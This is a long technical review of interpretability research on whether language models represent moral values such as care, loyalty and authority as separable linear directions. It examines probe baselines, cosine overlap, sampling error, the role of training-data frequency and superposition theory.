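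Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, tried joint fitting on 256 visual concepts in a model of images and captions. The typical overlap, measured as a root-mean-square cosine, fell from 0.171 to 0.111. This was still above the roughly 0.06 expected for random directions in their 256-dimensional space, perhaps because the model really stores related concepts close together, or because some concepts had no label. They also trained small add-on networks to push the directions further apart, without changing the underlying model, and the overlap fell to 0.057. But ordinary group averages detected the concepts better, with an average AUC of 0.907 against 0.868 for the full method, because removing the contribution of neighbouring concepts also removed useful clues.

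### When a common value gets a high score

Another problem comes from how common a value is in the test. Pan and colleagues took 1,255 climate questions from the website Stack Exchange and had the model DeepSeek label each one, yes or no, for twelve candidate values. They merged the twelve values into four and trained a probe for each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A classifier that always answers yes finds every positive case, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share p of questions that involve the value, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The last column shows this score, on the assumption that the F1 is for the yes answers:

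| Value | Share of questions | Probe F1 | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Technology and economics | 38.2% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Future ethics | 49.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Social justice | 27.6% | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The probe for factual accuracy scores below a baseline that always gives the same answer, even though factual accuracy looks like the most separable value. Social justice looks the least separable, but its probe beats the same kind of baseline by 0.22, about twice the margin for future ethics.

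Pan and colleagues do not say which version of F1 they used. They most likely used F1 for the yes answers, since that is the default for yes-or-no labels in scikit-learn, a standard software package for this kind of work. The main alternative is the plain average of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no. With that version, always giving the same answer would score at most 0.48 on factual accuracy, and 0.93 would be an excellent result.

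If the factual accuracy score is an average that includes the rare class, it would be surprisingly high. Only about 108 questions do not involve factual accuracy, and the probe would have to pick them out with an F1 of nearly 0.9. The probe for social justice had three times as many positive examples and reached only 0.65. However, the scores for factual accuracy varied more between test rounds than the others did, which fits an average that includes a rare class.

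A third version weights the two F1 scores by class size. The best constant answers would then score 0.87 for factual accuracy and 0.61 for social justice, so neither probe would do much better. Factual accuracy is either the cleanest of the four values or one of the least clean, depending on the version. An AUC for each value would resolve this ambiguity.

The labels for present-day equity, care, fair procedure and liberty, four of the original twelve values, correlate with each other at 0.46 to 0.64. By the formula above, a difference of means would give these values' directions cosines of roughly 0.76 to 0.91 even if the model stored the values on perpendicular directions.

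Merging them into "social justice" avoids that problem but changes what the probe detects. A question counts as positive if any of the four is present, so the merged value covers 27.6% of questions, although no part covers more than 18.3%. This raises the score for answering yes to every question from at most 0.31 to 0.43. The names of merged values can also mislead. Future ethics combines ecology, precaution, resilience and obligations to future generations. Dropping ecology would change the labels of 10% of the questions, compared with only 1.7% for dropping obligations to future generations, so the future ethics probe largely detects ecology.

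### Six moral probes and their comparison sets

Reblitz-Richardson examined the effect of the comparison set more closely than most. Working from hand-written examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral counterpart, and automatic checks reduced them to 240. Each of the six foundations, including liberty, had 32 pairs for training and eight for testing.

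The near-perfect accuracies are weak evidence of separability. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but is trained on only 64 sentences. With more dimensions than sentences, a flat boundary can almost always reproduce any set of labels, including random ones, so only accuracy on the test sentences is informative. Each foundation has just 16 test sentences, and the headline figure is the highest accuracy from any of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that even a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

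He therefore relied on the directions. The average cosine between them was 0.26. It would be 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content and 0 if it had six unrelated ones. Every pair of foundations had a positive cosine.

The six non-moral concepts he used for comparison were sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, and their probes were also perfect at their best layers. When he compared non-moral concepts with a single set of 40 neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations.

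When concepts share a neutral set, every direction includes whatever distinguishes that set from the other texts. Suppose each direction is a common part c plus a part s of its own, and the separate parts are perpendicular to each other and to c. Then

cosine = |c|² / (|c|² + |s|²)

A cosine of 0.53 means the common part is slightly longer than the part specific to the concept. Concepts as unrelated as tense and topic can therefore look more entangled than care and fairness just because they share a comparison set.

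The matched neutral sentences rule out this explanation for most of the 0.26. The comparison with non-moral concepts is less convincing, because tense and topic have little in common, whereas the six foundations all concern morality. Six emotions or six areas of law would be a fairer comparison, and they might overlap as much as the foundations do.

The overlap was similar in the other two models, with layer averages of 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE. The research institute Ai2 trained all three models on comparable text, so these results do not show whether the overlap would differ with other training data. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the six directions span five independent dimensions after he subtracted their average, but six random directions would do the same.

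His test of Moral Foundations Theory could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. He compared the theory's split, with care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other, with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten ways in all, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the theory's split had ranked first. Its best rank was fourth in OLMo-2 1B (p = 0.40) and third in the larger OLMo-2 7B (p = 0.30), which still counts slightly against a strong grouping.

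He also examined 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. If activations added up, as in the derivation above, the direction for care–authority dilemmas should lie in the plane formed by the care and authority directions. On average, only 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes of uninvolved foundations. The foundations contribute, but most of the direction reflects something else, perhaps the conflict itself or the storytelling style. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs, so noise probably lowered both figures.

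The dilemmas also show how much the threshold matters. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the original probes to dilemmas with their thresholds unchanged, accuracy was only 61% in OLMo-2 1B, and authority and loyalty were close to chance. Yet for every foundation, the same directions scored the moral text higher than its neutral twin in over 95% of pairs. The change of style had shifted all the scores, so the old thresholds were in the wrong place. The model would therefore seem to barely detect authority in stories if measured by accuracy or F1, but to detect it very well if measured by ranking.

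Scale caused a similar problem in his noise experiment. On average, the probes in OLMoE failed at a noise level of 2.2, compared with 5.0 in OLMo-2 1B, which makes OLMoE's moral representations look fragile. But OLMoE's activations are smaller, and when he scaled the noise to activation size, the levels were 8.2 and 10.0.

### Different methods, different overlaps

Reblitz-Richardson used two methods to find a direction for each foundation from the same sentences. At the first layer, the average cosine between foundations was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with differences of means. The two methods' directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only about 0.7.

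Overlapping content could explain much of the higher figure. Each sentence has only one label, but a sentence about betraying a friend may well involve harm and cheating too. Suppose the model stored all six foundations on perpendicular directions of equal strength, and 17.5% of each foundation's sentences also touched on each of the other five. The difference-of-means directions for any two foundations would then have a cosine of 0.41.

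The measured overlap between values also depends on the layer. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosine similarity between the fairness and loyalty probes rose from 0.18 at the first layer to 0.29 in the middle and 0.35 at the last.

The climate data contains a more extreme example. Pan and colleagues found directions for social justice and future ethics in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by four methods:

| Method | Cosine |
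|---|---|
| Probes trained on labelled questions | 0.21 |
| Prompts with and without a persona, averaged over all questions | 0.87 |
| A single pair of contrasting prompts | 0.81 |
| Main axis of variation in the differences between prompts | −0.66 |

The figure is probably negative only by accident, because either end of an axis of variation can be labeled positive. In this model, the social justice axis has a negative cosine with each of the other three axes, so reversing it would make all three cosines positive.

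The high figures arise partly because every persona was compared with the same neutral prompt. To find the persona directions, Pan and colleagues recorded the model's activations as it answered as, for example, an environmental justice advocate, then subtracted its activations under the neutral prompt. All four personas move the model away from neutrality, and a single common component accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among the four directions. Pan and colleagues interpret this component as a general tendency to be opinionated. A shared neutral set similarly gave tense and topic a high cosine.

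Low cosines can also mislead. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied what Llama-3.1-8B does when a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's. They used three methods to find a direction that predicts which instruction the model will follow. Accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for a trained probe, and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected difference of means, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The uncorrected direction had an average cosine of only 0.02 with the corrected one and 0.07 with the probe. Because two directions for the same distinction can be nearly perpendicular, a low cosine between directions for two different values is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

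The number of categories also matters. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares gender, which has two classes in its data, with profession, which has 28. Gender takes up a single dimension, which can hold little information about 28 professions, while the much larger space for profession can hold more information about gender. So one concept can be disentangled from another without the reverse being true. The same problem could affect a comparison between a two-way political label and a set of five or six moral foundations.

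### Small samples make directions look separate

A direction computed from a small set of texts contains random error that depends on the particular texts. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in each language. They repeatedly split the test topics into halves of about 30 pairs each, computed a difference-of-means direction from each half, and calculated the cosine between the two directions.

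Across four models, the average cosine between sentiment directions computed from two halves of the data was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In one model, the directions from the two Yoruba halves had a cosine of 0.10, yet the probe was 62.5% accurate. Probe weights were even less repeatable than differences of means in all 23 comparisons. So although a probe may give a less tilted direction when labels overlap, that direction may also have more random error.

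Random error makes different values look more separate, because errors in unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Said and colleagues give a standard correction. If the two halves of each text collection agree at r, then directions from two full collections should have a cosine of about

2r / (1 + r)

even if the model uses exactly the same direction for both. At r = 0.8 this is 0.89, but at r = 0.2 it is only 0.33. Two values that really overlap at 0.8 would then appear to overlap at about 0.27. This affects rare values in particular. With few texts, a value can look blurred in a probe test and cleanly separate in a comparison of cosines, for the same reason.

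Large samples can confirm small differences between nearby concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derives 1,036 concept directions from stories, using 1,000 stories for each pole of a concept. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for care versus harm and warmth versus coldness have a cosine of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.16 between warmth versus coldness and the other concepts. The two directions overlap heavily but are still distinct, since every concept was separated from its nearest neighbour by at least 2.4 times the estimated random error.

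Reblitz-Richardson checked the stability of the probe's directions by drawing 32 pairs with replacement from his original 32, retraining the probe and repeating this 200 times. From the seventh layer on, the average cosine between the new directions and the original was above 0.8, with one marginal exception. In the first six layers, most averages were below 0.8. Care was the least stable foundation and sanctity the most stable. This is an easier test than comparing probes trained on separate halves of the data, because every new sample reuses the original sentences.

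A harder test used 30 published moral vignettes, five per foundation. He computed difference-of-means directions from them in OLMo-2 7B and compared these with the directions from his own sentences. The cosine between the two directions was 0.19 for care, 0.14 for fairness and 0.07 for authority. Within either collection, the average cosine between different foundations was at least about 0.4. Changing the texts therefore changed a direction more than changing the foundation did, although with only five vignettes per foundation, random error must account for some of this.

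The foundations overlapped more in the vignettes, with an average cosine of up to 0.62. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the small sample, but independent errors would lower the cosine. A more likely explanation is that the vignettes share a style that the neutral sentences lack. All six foundations had the same neutral baseline in this test, so that style would be part of every direction.

Random error also changes how to read his results on training. He measured the probes in 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 training steps:

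| Training step | Average cosine | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

At step 0 the probes are at chance, so their directions are mostly noise, and noisy directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Some of the later rise in cosine must therefore come from the probes starting to find a real signal, so the rise does not by itself show that the foundations begin separate and then become entangled. The decline after step 5,000 is more informative because accuracy hardly changes. The foundations seem to keep moving apart slowly after the probes reach their maximum accuracy. This result depended on fixing the random seed, because an earlier run without a fixed seed produced spurious jumps between about 0.28 and 0.38, which is larger than the decline.

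### Controls for a claim of separability

A claim that a model separates two values needs several controls:

- The test should include texts with each value alone, and the researchers should report how strongly the labels correlate. If the correlation is substantial, they should fit the directions jointly.
- The values need testing against each other as well as against neutral text. A detector for authority that also responds to loyalty can still score perfectly against sentences about the weather.
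- The score needs a realistic baseline. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the type of conflict, the style of the instructions and which side gave which instruction. It reached 0.80, so their difference of means, at 0.81, had added almost nothing. Shuffling the labels brought accuracy down to about 0.50, which confirmed that the procedure did not create a signal by itself.
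- Surface features need checking even when a direction is very stable. In a Yoruba test on the model AfroLlama, Said and colleagues found a layer where the two halves agreed at 0.94. The supposed sentiment direction there had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.
- Researchers should choose the layer and the threshold on different texts from those they report results on. Said and colleagues chose layers on ten topics and tested them on the other fifteen.
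- Directions need an estimate of random error, preferably from halves with no topics in common. Without one, a low cosine could mean either separate values or too few texts.
- An overlap between moral values needs comparing with the overlap in a similarly related family of concepts, using the same method and the same kind of neutral texts.
- Independent control needs a steering test of its own. Mueller and colleagues found that most of the features they examined tracked a single concept, but steering one of them often changed several.

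## Does a value become separable because the training text mentions it often?

The simplest explanation for why some values are more cleanly separable than others is that the training text mentions them more often. If the text mentions care a million times and loyalty ten thousand times, the model has more examples from which to learn what care is. The best evidence for this idea concerns facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, because researchers can count how often the training text mentions the city and the country together.

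### Facts that a model sees often

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 kinds of fact, which they call relations. Each links subjects to objects. For example, "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". At a middle layer, the model has an activation for the subject, s. By the last layer it has turned this into another activation, o, at the end of the prompt, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two. Merullo and colleagues wanted to know whether one linear map could stand in for all of it, for every musician:

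o ≈ Ws + b

To find W, they calculate how much each coordinate of o would shift if each coordinate of s changed very slightly. They do this for eight examples of the relation and average the results. The constant b is the average of o − Ws.

They then test the map by running it backwards. Suppose they want the model to answer "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens. An approximate inverse of W, written W⁺, gives the change in s that should produce that answer:

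new s = s + W⁺(o for guitar − o for trumpet)

They put the new s into the model and run the remaining layers as usual. The causality score is the share of such edits that switch the model's answer to the intended one. This tests whether the later layers use the information, which a probe does not.

They searched the roughly two trillion tokens of text used to train the OLMo models and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the chunk of text that a model reads at once. They compared these counts with causality scores at eight stages of training. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they used counts from its whole corpus.

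Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times subject and object appeared together, 0.66 with mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 with mentions of the object alone. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each count accounts for, about 67%, 44% and 35%. How often a text mentions Miles Davis along with a trumpet therefore predicts causality better than how often it mentions him.

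There also seem to be frequency thresholds for good linear maps. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together, on average, more than about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference how early in training the model reached the threshold. After 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, relations already above it were very likely to have good linear maps. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

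Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, but the causality score was only 44%. Although the model could give most of the answers, it didn't store them in a way that a single linear map could capture. The same could be true of a value. A model might judge disloyalty well in its answers even if no single direction can be used to detect or steer loyalty, so a failed probe or steering attempt is poor evidence that the model doesn't understand the value.

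All of this evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because that would require retraining models on altered text, which is expensive. Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways (capitals appear in lists, tables and quizzes, and most stars don't). *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) similarly found that, for single words, frequency affected the geometry of the representations throughout training, but it could not separate this effect from those of some of the other factors it tested.

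### Why training favours linear representations

The thresholds suggest when linear representations form, but not why. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation in which frequency plays surprisingly little part.

They start from a simplified world with a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each token has its own combination of answers. For example, "king" is royal and not female, while "queen" is royal and female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves open whether it is female.

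The model gives each context x a list of numbers f(x) and each token y a list g(y), and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If we divide the probability of "king" by that of "queen" and take the logarithm, we get

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

The difference g(king) − g(queen) therefore controls the odds between the two words. Sex has a linear representation if this difference points in the same direction as g(man) − g(woman) and the difference for every other pair of words that differ only in sex.

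One way to get this result is to assume matched log-odds, meaning that in each context that leaves sex open, the odds of the male word against the female word are the same for every pair. Then f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) equals f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) for all of those contexts. If the vectors g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) differ, they differ only in directions perpendicular to every such f(x), so they have the same projection onto the space that those f(x) span.

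The condition, which Jiang and colleagues themselves call "stringent", requires that nothing in the context shift the odds. For a value like care, the odds of "kind" against "cruel" would have to be the same after "The nurse was" and "The torturer was". That holds when concepts are independent of each other, but values rarely are. The condition constrains only the ratio between two probabilities, so how often the training text mentions a value doesn't determine whether the value meets it, although Merullo and colleagues describe the condition as frequency-based.

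The other route is through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors, and it starts from contexts that do settle the concept. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. An exponential never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two words further apart. Let v be the difference between a male word and its female counterpart, w₁ the list for a context that calls for the male word, and w₀ the list for one that calls for the female word. The error to reduce is

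L = exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v)

This is the same problem as training a classifier to put w₁ on one side of a boundary and w₀ on the other. Mathematicians already knew that gradient descent on this kind of error gradually turns v towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two sides. That direction depends on w₁ and w₀ but not on the pair of words, so king − queen and man − woman both turn towards it and their cosine approaches 1. If the context lists also train, and start out perpendicular and equal in length, they line up with the same direction.

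The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem and describes the limit of endless training, where frequency no longer matters. In real training, which is finite, a common concept gets more of these training updates than a rare one and so should get closer to the limit. That would fit the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found, although the theory does not predict them.

The theory also suggests that the variety of the training text matters. Jiang and colleagues work through a case with three concepts in which the model learns from contexts that determine only two of them. The direction for one of those two then depends on the value of the other. Similarly, the difference between fair and unfair might point one way for kind acts and another way for cruel ones until the model has learned from a wider range of contexts. A thousand near-identical complaints about unfair bosses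 might therefore do less to give fairness its own direction than a hundred varied ones.

Their simulations support the general result but do not test frequency. With three to seven concepts linked at random, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. However, they drew every probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so no concept was rare. In Llama-2, a real language model, differences for the same concept also lined up better than differences for different concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations. Since f(x) and g(y) are combined only at a model's output, the theory concerns the final layer, whereas most studies of values examine earlier layers.

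### From facts to values

Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work because these relations are hard to count. Language models associate pilots with men, for example, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

In an appendix, they also tested eight commonsense relations, such as that between a fruit and its skin colour. The correlation between co-occurrence and causality dropped to 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation instead of 67%. With eight independent data points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual level. They suspect that the drop is partly due to how co-occurrence was counted, since a text can explain what historians do without ever putting "researching history" next to "historian".

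Values are even harder to count, because there is no pair of terms to look for and mentioning a value is different from expressing it. A count of the word "care" would miss "She gave up her lunch break to comfort a crying child" but include "Health care premiums rose again", which has nothing to do with kindness.

*Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) shows how explaining a model's values by word frequency can mislead. It counts moral terms in two public datasets used to fine-tune the model Zephyr. "Care" and "caring" are the most frequent, and terms for the other moral foundations have broadly similar frequencies. The paper takes this to explain why models such as Falcon invoke care so often. But Falcon has its own training data, and the count includes every use of "care", whatever its meaning.

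Longer word lists do not solve the problem. The usual list is the Moral Foundations Dictionary. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, its first version had around 32 words per foundation and its second averages around 210 per category. A longer list produces more matches, so a difference in counts between two foundations partly reflects the lengths of their lists. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) used an adapted first version with 39 terms for loyalty and 80 for purity (another name for sanctity).

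How often a text mentions a value depends on what counts as a mention, which even human readers have to decide. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* examined conversations between children and their caregivers. The sentences it classes under purity and degradation are mainly about physical cleanliness and dirt. Sanctity is a common theme in these conversations if telling a toddler that something is dirty counts as moral language, but it could be one of the rarest if not.

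Some values may also be hard to separate for reasons unrelated to frequency. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one language model label texts for a concept and another work out the concept from the labels. This worked well for concepts that show up in a short stretch of text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Concepts tied to identity and social groups seemed to have a limit that larger models would not overcome, although people agreed reasonably well on most of the concepts the models struggled with. The experiment measures communication between models, not the directions inside them. But loyalty depends on who belongs to which group, so it might be hard to identify however often the training text mentions it.

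### How common is moral language?

Moral talk is less common than people think. For *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) had 542 Americans carry a device that recorded short snippets of their day. Trained readers found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 transcribed snippets. A computer analysis of about 112,000 Facebook posts found it in 2.2%. Other people estimated, on average, that 21.5% of their own conversation touched on morality.

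They also asked how often each foundation came up within those moral conversations. The average estimates were 33.5% for care, 20.5% for fairness, 17.8% for loyalty, 16.5% for authority and 15.5% for purity. If frequency explains separability, the foundations should rank in about the same order by how separable they are inside models.

The match is weak. The estimated order has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the order of Skórski's classifiers on Reddit posts and 0.7 with their order on tweets. With only five foundations, two random orderings would agree at least that well about 18% and 12% of the time, respectively. The base models that Yu and colleagues tested fit even less well, because authority separated best and loyalty worst, while people put loyalty slightly ahead of authority. The estimates are also guesses about conversation, not web pages, by people who overestimated the total more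 than fourfold.

Collections of labelled posts can't supply better counts, because the share of comments about fairness in them mostly reflects which forums the researchers chose. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) contains 16,123 comments from 12 forums. Skórski notes that these include forums on US and French politics and one where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

Data from books cover a longer period but don't rank the foundations either. Wheeler and colleagues tracked 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. Purity words declined steeply until about 1980 and then recovered, loyalty words became steadily more common, and harm words rose sharply after 1980. Because the method scales each word to its own peak, it shows trends but not whether one foundation is more common than another. The fairness words did not follow a common trend. When the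 researchers split them into random halves, the two halves had a correlation of −0.82 over time. So any estimate of how often English books mention fairness depends heavily on which words we count and when the books were published.

None of these sources shows how often web text expresses each foundation. Yu and colleagues searched web documents and found many authority features but no clear loyalty ones, which fits their ranking of the two. This is the closest the sources come to evidence for frequency, but the documents were used to help describe features, and nobody counted how many dealt with loyalty.

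### Are all the foundations common enough?

If values have thresholds like the ones for facts, all five foundations are probably far above them. Two trillion tokens make about ten billion passages of 200 tokens each. Suppose 2.2% of them have moral content, as on Facebook, and only one in a hundred of those is about loyalty. The training text would then contain about 2.2 million passages about loyalty. OLMo-7B needed about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair for a factual relation, so a relation with a hundred pairs needed about 100,000. A value is more varied than a fact and may take many more examples to learn, but there would be about 22 times as many passages about loyalty.

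On this view, frequency would determine whether a model has a usable direction for a very obscure value, such as the honour code of a small religious order, but it would explain little about why loyalty is harder to separate than care.

The results for OLMo-2 1B fit this account. By step 5,000 of training, Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the six foundations were almost perfect on average. If some foundations are much rarer than others in the training text, the model had trained on enough examples of even the rarest by then, though a harder test might have revealed differences. He attributes the arrangement of the foundation directions to "corpus statistics" but reports no counts of moral language in the training text. Such a count looks feasible, because Merullo and colleagues have already built a tool for searching the training text of earlier OLMo models.

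Pretraining frequency also cannot explain why results differ between tests of the same model, since the model's training text is the same in each. Skórski's loyalty classifier, for example, did very well on the Baltimore tweets but poorly on those from the hate-speech collection, with the same underlying model. Frequency could still limit how well any test can do, but much of the difference between published rankings must come from something else.

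### Changing the training text

The direct way to test the effect of frequency is to train several models on texts that differ in how often a concept appears. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) did this for a task that requires comparing two entities. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever entity they had seen more often. They later learned the correct method only if examples of the task exceeded a critical share of the training data. With no examples, or a share of 0.01%, they never learned it and relied on the order of the two options instead. This supports the idea of a frequency threshold for learning a skill, but it doesn't show that one exists for forming a direction.

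The experiment that comes closest to testing values concerns toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. They measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. One group of features had high entanglement when it was rare in the training data, but its entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' level, around 0.8, as they added more examples of it.

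They then trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each share. They trained a toxicity probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was concentrated among the heads with the most accurate probes, which matter most for steering.

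The effect on steering was larger. They steered 30 heads away from toxicity and scored the output from 0 to 100 on prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, which rises as steering does more damage:

| 4chan text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
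| 0%, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with steering it was usually less toxic at the same prediction error. At an error of about 2.85, it scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, compared with 19.8 for the clean model. On the other collection, it had no advantage at that error (14.3 against 13.3 for the clean model), although weak steering reduced its toxicity to about the level that medium steering achieved in the clean model, with a lower prediction error. Above 10% 4chan text, steered toxicity began to rise again but stayed below that of the clean model.

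Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity becomes less entangled as a model trains on more toxic text, but they showed this directly only in the toy network. In Olmo-1B, they measured probe accuracy and the effects of steering. They did not measure the overlap between toxicity and other concepts, which can stay the same even as the toxicity direction gets stronger.

It is also unclear whether frequency was responsible. Adding 4chan text adds slang, politics and a particular style along with the abuse, and it increases the total text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The clean model had probably seen few blatant examples of toxicity, so the extra text may have helped by sharpening the contrast. Still, this is the best evidence so far that changing the training text can make a value-like concept easier to steer. The drop-off above 10% suggests that adding more 4chan text does not always help.

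### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary how often the training text expresses one value and keep everything else the same. Loyalty is a good candidate because it often separates poorly and models confuse it with authority.

Researchers could start from an open collection of web text and use a classifier, checked by human readers, to find passages that express loyalty. They would then train copies of a small model on versions of the text containing 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3 times the original number of these passages. They would replace each removed passage with one from the same source on a similar topic that doesn't express loyalty. To triple the number, they would need new passages, because repeating existing ones adds mentions without adding variety. The proportion of loyalty passages that also involve authority would be the same in every version.

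If about 2 passages in 10,000 concern loyalty, as guessed earlier, then with 20 billion tokens the four versions would contain roughly 220, 2,200, 22,000 and 66,000 such passages. These counts range from well below to well above the 4,000 co-occurrences that OLMo-1B needed for facts.

The researchers would also need a set of models in which the number of loyalty passages stays fixed but the proportion that also involve authority changes, say from 10% to 70%. This would separate the effect of frequency from that of co-occurrence. To separate mentioning from expressing, they could remove words like "loyal" and "traitor" from the passages in some versions while keeping the loyal and disloyal acts.

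They would then test every model on the same human-written texts. They would measure how well loyalty separates from neutral text and from authority, how much the loyalty and authority directions overlap after correcting for random error, and how much steering one changes the other.

The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing time. Each of Li and colleagues' models took at most 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, or 192 processor-hours. Testing four frequencies and two levels of overlap with authority, with three repeats of each combination, would take 24 models and at most about 4,600 processor-hours. Larger models might have lower thresholds, as they seem to for facts, so at least part of the experiment would need repeating with larger models.

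If frequency is the main cause, loyalty should become easier to separate from authority as the number of passages grows, at both levels of overlap. If frequency is only a minimum requirement, separation should improve up to some number of passages and then level off. If ordinary training text already contains at least that many, something else would have to explain why loyalty separates poorly in today's models. Comparing the models with different amounts of overlap would show whether the cause is that loyalty often appears alongside authority.

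## Why do values that occur together in text come to share a direction?

The idea that values become entangled because they occur together in text rests on a theory about small artificial networks and on comparisons between language models and people. The theory supports the idea only in part, because in some of those networks, features that always occur together have perpendicular directions. Nobody has yet tested the idea by varying how often loyalty appears with authority in the training text while keeping loyalty's overall frequency the same.

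### More features than dimensions

A network is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap. Researchers had already speculated about this before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks trained only to compress a list of numbers and then restore it.

Each number in the list x is a feature, such as how strongly a text concerns care, and most features are zero most of the time. The network squeezes the features into a smaller number of dimensions, h, and then reconstructs them as x′:

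h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ. In this toy model, importance stands in for salience because it sets how much tracking a feature lowers the weighted error. Sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent, stands in for rarity.

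Without the ReLU, the error behaves like

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows as directions overlap. In this version it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions, so the network keeps the most important ones, perpendicular to each other, and drops the rest.

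The ReLU lets some features overlap with few errors. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. When only the first is active, the reading for the second is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are active. If each is independently active in 5% of inputs, that happens in one input in 400, whereas dropping one of the features would cause an error in one input in 20.

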